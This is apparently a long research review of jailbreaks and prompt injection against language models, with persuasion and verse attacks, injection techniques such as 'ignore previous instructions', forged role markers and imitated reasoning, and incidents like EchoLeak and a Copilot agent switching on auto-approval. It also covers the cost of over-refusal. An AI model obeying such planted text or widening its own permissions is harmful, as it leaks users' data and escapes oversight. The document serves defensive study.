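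Their first experiment tested GPT-3.5. A language model rewrote 42 harmful requests with each of the 40 techniques, in 20 versions each, making 33,600 prompts. On inspection, about 93% of the prompts used the intended technique and fewer than 10% overlapped with devices such as fictional scenes, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of giving the model reasons to comply. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. An earlier study found that this scoring method agreed well with human raters.

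GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but often complied with the persuasive versions. Logical appeals and endorsements from authoritative sources worked best, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request. Threats generally did worse. The ranking also depended on the topic. Logical appeals worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while the opposite was true of negative emotional appeals.

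The second experiment produced the paper's best-known figure, a success rate of at least 92% on Llama-2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and tried the 40 techniques on each in turn, starting a new conversation every time, until one worked. They allowed ten rounds of this, or up to 400 attempts per request. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance needed to reach 92% would be given by

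$$1-(1-p)^{400}=0.92,\qquad p\approx 0.006$$

So a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would have been enough to reach 92%. The real rates varied by technique and request, and the GPT-3.5 results suggest that many were far higher. Still, the 92% measures how often a patient attacker can eventually succeed, and is weak evidence of how often a single persuasive message works.

Within three rounds, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama-2, 86% to GPT-3.5 and 88% to GPT-4. It succeeded on none of the requests to Claude 1 or Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain the difference, but didn't test this.

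*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) tested handwritten prompts from jailbreaking forums, many of which used personas or invented scenarios, on models of the same generation as those in the persuasion study. The prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time on Llama-2, 2% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. These rates are much lower than the persuasion rates, but they are per attempt, while the persuasion rates allow many attempts at each request, so the two papers don't show that persuasion works better than personas. The low rates are also unreliable because the GPT-4 judge agreed with human reviewers on only 67.5% of the handwritten attacks.

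### Persuasion and claimed roles on later models

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extended Zeng and colleagues' list of persuasion techniques to 42 by splitting "exploiting weakness" into three, one of which is impersonating an authority. That paper studies how models persuade people, while the experiments described here study the reverse.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how often GPT-4o-mini complied with objectionable requests with and without persuasion. It complied 33.3% of the time without persuasion and 72.0% of the time with it. This result is easier to interpret than the 92%, because it has a baseline and doesn't depend on hundreds of retries. The researchers now describe the study as preliminary.

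Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, the experiment comprised 126,000 conversations, and appeals to authority and to what other people do could still win compliance. All three are small, cheap models by their makers' standards. The results may not predict how larger models would respond, since GPT-4 gave way sooner than GPT-3.5 in Zeng's experiment.

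There is a little evidence on larger models. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a language model wrote attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. For one harmful request, the attacking model claimed that the material was for graduate-level research. Claude and Gemini both complied with the first message, and their replies got the maximum harm score. This shows that an unsupported claim of academic purpose could still work on leading models in early 2026, but it gives almost no idea how often, because the experiment had only five conversations per model and the attacking model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini.

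All of these are jailbreaks, in which the user makes the claim. Claims planted in data succeeded much less often in the one comparable test here. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes a widely used injection template that poses as the user and asks the assistant to do another job first. The template succeeded 0.4% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to each scenario succeeded only 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6% of the time on the same models.

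Models may have learned to discount a claimed identity in a document, but developers have also had plenty of time to train against this template, which puts its claim inside a false tag as well. The paper attributes some of the low rates to weak attacks and suggests that attack research has fallen behind defence. A fair test would give the same false claim to the same model twice, once in the user's message and once in a retrieved document.

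### Harmful requests in verse and in stories

Verse differs from all four devices because a poem can reword a request without changing the situation or adding a reason to comply. Damianakis and Psounis classify rewording that keeps the meaning as obfuscation. In practice, though, poems bring in characters and imagined settings, and researchers have treated verse and stories as one line of work.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on 25 models from nine companies. One used 20 handwritten poems in English and Italian. The other compared 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark, with machine-written verse versions of the same prompts.

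The same group, Icaro Lab, followed this with two more studies. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, wrote 40 short stories and asked models to analyse them. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, recast AILuminate prompts in five literary or scholarly styles and again added an analysis task. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) repeated the comparison between verse and prose on Qwen3-14B, which the original study did not include.

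| Study | Material | Models | Success, plain | Success, recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Bisconti and colleagues | 20 handwritten poems | 25 | – | 62% |
| Converted prompts, same study | 1,200 prompts | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% |
| Stories, Bisconti and colleagues | 40 stories | 26 | – | 71.3% |
| Five styles, Galisai and colleagues | 7,047 items | 31 | 3.8% | 55.1% |
| *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* | 1,200 in verse, 1,197 in prose | 1 | 10.4% | 46.9% |

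The 1,200 converted prompts are the strongest evidence in the table because the same models also answered the plain version of each one, and the rise from 8% to 43% is very large. Qwen3-14B shows a similar rise, which confirms the effect on another model. But those prompts came from the same benchmark and the same kind of conversion, so the effect could still be peculiar to that method. The Qwen3-14B study also includes 40 hand-labelled prompts, in which 7 of 20 verse prompts and 6 of 20 prose prompts drew unsafe replies. That sample is too small to overturn the larger result, but it is a reason to want more human labelling.

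The average of 43% combines very different results for different companies. Verse raised the attack success rate from 9.9% to 72.0% on DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% on Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% on OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6% with verse, and GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe reply to any of the 20 handwritten poems. The word "universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. Whatever the weakness is, some developers had mostly dealt with it by late 2025, at least for verse that a machine writes in one attempt.

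The 62% for handwritten poems deserves less weight. The paper reports no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. One caption also labels them the "Top 20" poems, but the paper doesn't explain how they were ranked. If the researchers kept the poems that worked best, the rate is too high. With so few poems, small differences between models mean little, such as GPT-5 mini failing on one poem and GPT-5 on two. The 1,200 converted prompts support the paper's observation that smaller models in the GPT-5 family resisted better, with attack success rates of 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. The smaller models may simply have failed to understand the requests in the poems.

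Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people settled the uncertain cases. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and they could share blind spots with the models they graded. Five people checked 600 replies, only about 1% of the roughly 60,000 in the main comparison, and mostly agreed with the judges. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound because their labelling was conservative, but they also note that language-model judges tend to overstate harm, which would inflate the rates. They also counted compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some "successes" may have contained nothing usable.

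These are common problems in the field. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. These problems cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the existence of the effect, because a judge's errors would have to differ a lot between verse and prose to produce a gap of 35 percentage points.

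The story result is the hardest to interpret. The stories already contained some of the harmful material, so a response could be labelled "unsafe" partly for restating what the attacker had supplied. The paper predicted that the stories would work better than direct requests and ordinary fiction, but its main results don't compare them with either. It is also unclear whether the headline figure of 71.3% includes the other 30 stories, because the table that breaks it down by type of risk is described as covering the ten best-performing prompts.

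The five-style benchmark has a proper baseline and many more items, but it changes both the style and the task, which seems to matter. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded about 42% of the time with the recast prompts, compared with 8.7% with the converted verse. For Anthropic's models, the rates were 16.7% and 5.2%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of models. The newer models may simply be weaker, but the more likely cause is the analysis task, which gives the model a legitimate-looking job. Galisai and colleagues attribute the whole gap to a lack of "stylistic robustness", but their experiment can't support that without a condition that changes only the style.

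All of this work tested single user messages meant to elicit forbidden content. It doesn't show whether an assistant would follow an instruction written in verse on a web page, such as one to forward someone's email.

### What it costs to refuse

A developer could stop many of these attacks by training a model to refuse any request that comes with a persona, a story or a professional justification, but the model would then be useless for much of what people want from it. Novelists write about crimes, language teachers ask a model to play a rude waiter, and nurses mention their job because it changes what they need to know.

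None of the verse and story experiments would detect refusals of harmless requests, because they measured replies only to harmful ones. A model that refused every poem would get a perfect score. Some of the resistance may be of this kind. In the story study, models that refused usually turned down the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal answer, and they rarely identified the harmful material. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that such refusals come from general caution rather than recognition of the attack. A literature student with a harmless story might get the same answer. An easy improvement would be to test each model on harmless poems and stories too, and report the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

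Refusing persuasive messages would do just as much harm, because honest people also explain their requests with logical argument and by citing an authority, the techniques that worked best on GPT-3.5. Threats would be easier to ban, but they were among the less effective techniques. Zeng and colleagues also tried rephrasing each message before it reached the model. This cut the ten-round success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 60%, but it also altered harmless messages.

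Experiments on false refusals suggest that the way developers teach refusal is part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined harmless questions that look harmful. Models answered more of these questions when the training data used 15 varied refusal phrases instead of one stock phrase, and more still when it gave only the explanation, with no refusal phrase. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested a related idea, that models refuse harmless text because it resembles wording they learned to refuse. A scene from a crime novel contains a lot of such wording. If models rely on it this heavily, they could refuse the scene and still miss a harmful request in unfamiliar language. Simply making models more cautious would then reduce missed requests but increase false refusals.

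A better policy would treat fictional situations and stated reasons differently. A dangerous procedure is just as dangerous inside a story, so a model can play the character and write the scene while limiting usable detail as it would outside the story. A claimed real-world purpose is harder to handle because, if true, it changes what the model should say. A nurse who asks about a maximum safe dose should get a fuller answer than an anonymous stranger who seems to be in distress. Training a model to ignore everything people say about themselves would discard that information.

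Checking the claim outside the conversation avoids some of this loss. A hospital can verify its staff at login and state in the developer's instructions that the users are nurses, so the model gets this information through a channel the hospital controls. A freelance novelist or independent safety researcher usually has no institution to vouch for them, so the model has to rely mostly on their word and the content of the request.

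## Techniques that act on the instruction, its apparent source, its form or the reply

An attacker who emails an assistant an order to forward the sales figures can change how the order is phrased, where it seems to come from, how readable it is, or what the assistant may say in reply. These techniques can work without a story or a claim about the email's sender. Damianakis and Psounis put each of the four in its own class and pair each class with a weakness in the model and a type of defence. They based these pairings on reasoning and did not test defences class by class.

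### Instruction manipulation

The simplest injection is a direct instruction, such as a line at the end of an email telling the assistant to send the figures elsewhere. It works because models are trained to follow instructions and don't reliably distinguish them from text they are only meant to process.

An attacker can change the injected instruction itself. They can add "ignore previous instructions" to try to give it priority by cancelling whatever came before. They can also present it as one more step in the user's task, mark it as important, phrase it as a statement of fact, or make it a standing rule for text that arrives later. Alternatively, they can ask for something else that would produce the same result.

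One defence is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, so that it gives an instruction in an email less weight than the user's request. Another is task-drift detection, which checks whether the model has moved away from what the user asked for, sometimes by reading the model's internal activity. If the user asked for a summary, an attempt to email a stranger should stand out. It should be harder to spot if the user asked the assistant to deal with the day's finance emails, because that job could include sending figures to someone.

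### Structural spoofing

A chat model receives each message with markers showing who wrote it, and training teaches the model to rely on these markers. In structural spoofing, the attacker writes text that imitates the markers, so that an instruction in an email, for example, looks as if it came from the developer or the user.

Attackers can imitate role labels, special markers, trusted data fields, earlier turns of the conversation, or a tool's output. Hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by their labels, so even a model that has learned the ranking perfectly can obey a forged label. Damianakis and Psounis cite work in which fake markers inside a tool's output overrode the hierarchy.

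The matching defence is to separate trusted and untrusted text more clearly. A developer can put delimiters around a retrieved document, mark the text throughout to show its origin, or train a model to take instructions and data through separate channels. Microsoft's Spotlighting uses such marking, but the adaptive attack by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues nearly always got past it, so a model can evidently still follow instructions in a document whose origin is marked.

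Structural spoofing is easy to leave out of a test plan. It is common in LLMail-Inject, but only eight of the 29 earlier classification schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared in detail have a category for it.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes an instruction harder to inspect while keeping its meaning. The attacker may encode, misspell, translate or reword the instruction, split it into pieces, write it as code or bury it in irrelevant text. Meaningless strings that a program has optimised against a model usually count as obfuscation too.

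Disguised instructions exploit a gap between what the defences can detect and what the model can interpret. A filter may detect only plain English instructions, while the model can interpret dozens of languages and many encodings. Safety training can leave the same gap if it included few disguised examples.

Defenders can decode the text before checking it, but they have to anticipate the encoding. They can also measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *k* tokens, it is

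$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Gibberish gets a high score, so a filter can flag it. A fluent paraphrase or a good translation may score no higher than an ordinary email, and some harmless text, such as a list of serial numbers, scores high.

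Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an obfuscated injection exposed users' full chat histories in Grok, a commercial product from xAI.

### Output coercion

Output coercion puts a hard constraint on the reply. The attacker may dictate the reply's opening words or reasoning, forbid responses such as refusals or clarifying questions, or demand a format that leaves no room for them. A general request to answer carefully doesn't count.

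Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the context *C* and on the reply so far:

$$P(R\mid C)=\prod_{t}p(r_t\mid C,r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1})$$

Changing the first few words of a reply therefore changes the probability of everything that follows. Once the reply has passed the point where the model would normally decline or return to the user's task, the model tends to continue it. For the email assistant, that might be the point where it would ask the user whether to send the figures.

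Developers can't simply ban demands about format, because ordinary programs that read the model's replies may break if the model adds a friendly sentence at the top. Developers can instead limit who may write the start of a reply on the model's behalf, or have software reject replies that don't fit the format the application expects. They can also check the finished reply with a classifier, called a post-filter by Xu and colleagues. The classifier can catch forbidden content however the attacker obtained it. But an agent may already have sent an email by the time it writes its closing message, so the classifier would have to check the agent's actions as well.

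Six of the 13 benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled contain no output coercion. In another, PIArena, it appears in 57% of the templates.

### Authority, false records and hidden text

Some of these techniques are easy to confuse. It helps to ask where a defender could check for each one.

| What the attacker does | Category | Where a defender could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims authority in ordinary prose | Social engineering | A staff directory or login record |
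| Imitates the format of a trusted message | Structural spoofing | The application's record of where the text came from |
| Invents an earlier reply by the model | Structural spoofing | The stored conversation |
| Dictates the model's next reply | Output coercion | The reply and any actions |
| Hides ordinary words from a human reader | Delivery | The text as the model receives it |
| Disguises the words themselves | Obfuscation | The text after decoding |

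An attacker can claim authority in prose and through format at the same time. With AgentDojo's widely used template, for example, the attacker poses as the user in prose and puts the message inside a false tag. Better separation of channels might reveal that the tag is false, but the model could still treat the message inside it as the user's. In the 300 records that both a human and a model labelled, the two labellers never confused authority in prose with authority through format, so the rule for telling them apart is at least clear enough to be applied by the people who wrote it and a model that follows their instructions.

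A forged reply counts as structural spoofing even if it stops mid-sentence, inviting the model to finish it. It counts as output coercion only if the attacker explicitly tells the model to continue from given words. Likewise, a forged passage of the model's reasoning is spoofing, while an order about what to conclude is coercion. Reminding the model of something it really did agree to earlier is social engineering, because the attacker has forged nothing.

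Hidden text causes the most confusion because it can be hidden from people, from filters or from both. Most visitors to a web page don't see an instruction in its hidden comments, but the model and any text filter receive it in ordinary words. Encoded text can be visible to people and still get past a filter, and invisible characters can get past both. A filter can also fail to flag a plainly worded instruction because it looks like something written for a person, which is what EchoLeak relied on. Damianakis and Psounis class this as instruction manipulation because the attacker changes whom the instruction addresses without disguising the words.

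### How attacks combine classes

The median benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques. Nearly every template uses instruction manipulation, so a template with two classes usually combines instruction manipulation with one other class.

Damianakis and Psounis suggest that testers choose combinations to try from the pairs of classes that often occur together. However, a pair can be common mainly because one benchmark uses a lot of both classes. Social engineering and scenario framing appear together in 482 benchmark templates, although chance would predict only about 187 given how common each is overall. Most of that excess comes from BrowseSafe, which uses both so heavily that chance would predict about 450 joint appearances in that benchmark alone.

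Disclosed incidents are a better guide to what has worked on real products. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13, none of which needed more than three classes of technique. Not counting variants, four used only instruction manipulation, six used two classes and three used three. But most of the sampled templates in LLMail-Inject used three or more.

One possible reason is that the contestants knew they faced several defences and combined techniques in the hope that one would work, whereas security researchers who find a vulnerability in a product can stop once their demonstration succeeds. "Needed" is a little strong, though, because the comparison shows only which classes of technique each attack contained. Testing which were necessary would mean removing them one at a time and rerunning the attack.

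### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

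*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of an attack on Copilot. The attacker, who could be anyone outside the organisation, sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put sensitive information from the model's context into the reply, in a form that made the employee's browser send it out when the reply appeared, without the employee clicking on anything.

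Damianakis and Psounis find two classes of technique in the email. It uses instruction manipulation by wording its instructions as routine steps for the recipient and never mentioning AI. It also uses social engineering by giving compliance as a reason not to mention the email.

The attack got past four safeguards. The email's wording defeated two of them: a classifier meant to catch injections, and Copilot's practice of citing its sources, which might have drawn attention to the email. Gaps in the surrounding software defeated the other two, the removal of outside links from replies and a browser rule limiting where the page could load content from. If those two had held, the model might still have obeyed the email, but the stolen information would have stayed in the employee's own chat window. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* also treats the attack as a chain of bypasses that began with a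 single email.

Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside should not control what happens to internal documents, however innocent it sounds. A system that enforced this rule wouldn't have to guess whether a sentence was meant for a person or a model, which Ravia says is inherently difficult. Aim sells guardrails against this kind of attack, so its claim that existing public ones don't stop it deserves some caution, but the argument for restricting what outside emails can influence doesn't depend on that claim.

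### The Slack AI leak

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor disclosed a similar weakness in Slack AI, which answers questions by searching a workplace's messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who belongs to the workspace but not to the private channel that holds the information they want. The attacker posts instructions in a public channel. When a colleague asks about the private information, Slack AI can retrieve the planted message too, because it searches both public and private channels. Its answer then contains a link that, as Willison explained, sends the private data to the attacker's server if the colleague clicks it.

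Damianakis and Psounis label this attack as instruction manipulation plus structural spoofing. The planted message states what the attacker wants as a plain rule and presents the link in a fake system error. The spoofing label is debatable because their rules require a technique to act on the model, not only on a human reader, and the fake error also gives the colleague a reason to click. We can't tell how much the fake error influenced the model without testing the attack both with and without it.

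This attack was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because it required a member of the same workspace and a click from the victim. Slack announced a patch the day after the disclosure, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

### Where delivery mattered more than wording

Both attacks depended on an assistant that read strangers' text, had access to private data and could send information out. Security practitioners generally assume that no model behaviour can make this combination safe. The attackers' wording mattered, but they would have achieved much less if the assistant had lacked any one of these abilities.

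Several of the other incidents used ordinary text. An attack on Perplexity's Comet browser hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, and one on ChatGPT Atlas, another AI browser, left the instruction fully visible on the page. Counting variants, seven of the 13 incidents placed text where people were unlikely to notice it, for example in a code comment or tiny white type.

ShadowLeak, which is not among the 13, shows that how stolen data leaves a system can matter as much as how the injected instruction enters it. The attack used visually hidden text in an email to target ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the problem in August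 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

A rule that stops replies from contacting unknown sites doesn't need updating each time an attacker finds a new phrasing, although EchoLeak shows that such a rule can have gaps. Microsoft (2025) describes using fixed rules to block known routes for stealing data, alongside Spotlighting and injection classifiers. Microsoft's guidance for developers also advises them to assume that indirect injection will happen and to design systems that contain it.

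But stopping data from leaving doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In one attack on GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a code comment led the agent to turn on automatic approval for its own actions, which allowed it to run code on the developer's machine. A rule preventing the agent from changing its own permissions would have been more useful, because the attacker didn't need to get any data out to do damage.

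## Why models comply

A label such as "persona" or "structural spoofing" describes what an attacker wrote but doesn't explain why the model complied. Researchers have offered three main explanations: safety training has internal conflicts and gaps, models separate instructions from data poorly, and models misjudge who wrote a piece of text. All three could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about which attacks will work and which fixes will help.

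### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two aims against the third. The training method behind GPT-4, for example, maximises roughly

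$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

where *r* scores the reply *y* to a prompt *x*, KL measures how far the model π has moved from its earlier version π₀, and the last term rewards π for still predicting ordinary text well. The last two terms keep the model close to its old habits, so training has to trade safety off against them. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would have the same conflict.

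If they are right, a harmless instruction should get a model to produce harmful content when following it makes refusing awkward. They tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Dictating an eager opening for the reply worked on 7 requests, while a plain greeting worked on 2. Forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. The numbers are small, but the difference between 8 and none is fairly convincing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to claims that a request is for research or education, which strengthen the model's tendency to help.

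The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Models learn general abilities from a huge variety of text but learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so they can understand some requests that safety training never covered. A more capable model may therefore be easier to attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 1 of the 32 encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them, while GPT-4 complied with 11. The success of harmful requests written in verse also fits this pattern. So does the better resistance of the smallest GPT-5 models, if they resisted because they didn't understand the poems.

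Training a model to resist one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But the model also refused a harmless question inside the same role-play prompts, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect these models' weights or training data, so they inferred the causes from behaviour. "Competing objectives" is also rather flexible, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described as helpfulness overriding safety. Neither failure explains why an assistant would forward sales figures to a stranger, since safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to forward them.

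### Instructions and data in one stream

The second explanation deals with that case directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C says that a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts the next token. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, an undisguised order in an email should sometimes work, as it did in several of the disclosed incidents.

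Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data part of the prompt. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a standard test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. A model scores well if it carries out the unrelated instruction when it's in the instruction part and ignores it when it's in the data part. Damianakis and Psounis cite controlled measurements in which widely used models didn't do this reliably.

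The claim that there is "no inherent distinction" needs qualifying. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that modern chat software separates messages with reserved tokens that nobody can produce by typing. The input therefore contains reliable information about where each message came from, and they argue that even a two-layer network could look it up. However, a model does not have to rely on this information.

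Models also represent the distinction internally. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A classifier using the models' internal activations separated the two uses with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

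A model can register this distinction and still act wrongly. Language models process text in successive layers, and in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, the classifier could detect the distinction well before the layers where editing it had much effect. Changing activations along the instruction–data direction at layers up to 16 never altered which tool the model chose, but the same change at layers 18 to 22 altered 82–98% of choices. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, where early layers already revealed whether an attack was present, but edits before layer 19 barely affected compliance.

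The Qwen-2.5 experiment has two limitations. First, its prompts stated the command's role in words, inside a single user message, so it tested whether the model understood the task rather than whether the model treated text differently depending on the channel it came through. Second, the tool-choice test swapped activations between two user requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic. Both were instructions, so a direction that carried only the difference between instructions and data shouldn't have changed which tool the model chose. The direction probably carries other information as well by those later layers.

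### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, propose the third explanation. They think models do give some speakers more authority than others but identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, so an order on a web page works when it sounds like something a user wrote.

To test this, they needed to measure which source a model attributes to each token. Ordinary conversations are no use for that, because text labelled as the user's nearly always sounds like a user too. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placed every passage inside the markers for different sources: the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and tool output. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recover the source from the activation *h* at token *t*:

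$$P(\text{role}=r\mid h_t)=\frac{\exp(w_r\cdot h_t+b_r)}{\sum_{r'}\exp(w_{r'}\cdot h_t+b_{r'})}$$

Here *w* and *b* are the weights the probe learns for each role. The passages were identical across roles, so the probe could learn only the effect that the markers had on the model.

The first test of the probe used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a conversation about growing tomatoes. The probe gave the reasoning in that conversation an average score of 85% for "reasoning". The score was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% again when the whole conversation was marked as a user's message. In a larger test on four open models and 200 conversations, users' text scored 84% to nearly 100% for "user" when correctly marked, and 76–88% when marked as tool output. The false markers lowered the score by 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models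 had relied on markers to identify the text, the score would have fallen to about zero.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether models obey text that imitates their own reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Imitated reasoning raised compliance to 60% on average, with more than 80% for three of the models and 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models. In a data-theft test, an agent summarising a web page encountered a hidden instruction to send out a file of secrets. With the instruction alone, the agent tried to send the file at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it tried 26% of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%, depending on the model. Attempts counted even if the upload failed.

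In one control, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). In the other, rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose cut the success rate on harmful requests from 61% to 10%. Style mattered more than quality, which suggests the models weren't treating the argument as a reason to help.

Ye and colleagues also report that the probe's scores predict whether an attack succeeds. Across 626 attempts on harmful requests, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest "reasoning" scores to 90% in the group with the highest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the texts were imitations and half were reworded versions, and the two kinds differed a lot in both score and success rate. The agent experiment is better evidence because it kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it, over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b.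 The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command's "user" score rose, and the score still predicted success after controlling for the source claimed in the surrounding text.

### Style is not the only cue

Some models carry information about who wrote a message and use it, so the paper's further conclusion that models cannot distinguish sounding like a role from being one is too strong. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a number-guessing game in which a model had to work out its role from who had written a message, without being asked about authorship. Five of the seven model set-ups passed the study's test, and editing an internal mark of the message's source changed the role they played in the predicted direction.

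Edelman and colleagues found that models rely on both content and structure, in proportions that vary by model. In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, they planted orders that imitated the content and structure of a user's message. They then compared how often each model obeyed these orders with how often it obeyed the same orders from its real user.

| Model | Obeyed the user | Obeyed the planted text | Planted as a share of user |
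|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |

The last column matters most, because a model that refuses a malicious task from its user may refuse it from anyone. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the planted text about as much authority as they gave the user. The experiment made the attack easier by letting the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, while some real tools would filter them. The rates are still far above those AgentDyn measured on slightly older models with a widely used template.

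In a small artificial training set-up, Edelman and colleagues found that teaching a model to resist misleading content made it more susceptible to misleading structure. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against content-based attacks also left it vulnerable to structural ones. Their explanation is that many ways of telling speakers apart work equally well on ordinary training data, so a model can learn a fragile one and fail only when somebody attacks it. This resembles mismatched generalisation, except that the model fails to recognise a speaker rather than to refuse a request.

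### Distance from the usual assistant

Role confusion doesn't explain an ordinary persona attack very well, because a user who asks a model to play a smuggler isn't pretending to be the system or the model.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied what happens inside a model when it takes on a character. They had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and as 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. They then subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average for the usual assistant:

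$$v=\mu_{\text{assistant}}-\mu_{\text{characters}},\qquad \text{position}=\langle h,v\rangle$$

A high position means that the model's activation *h* is close to its usual assistant state.

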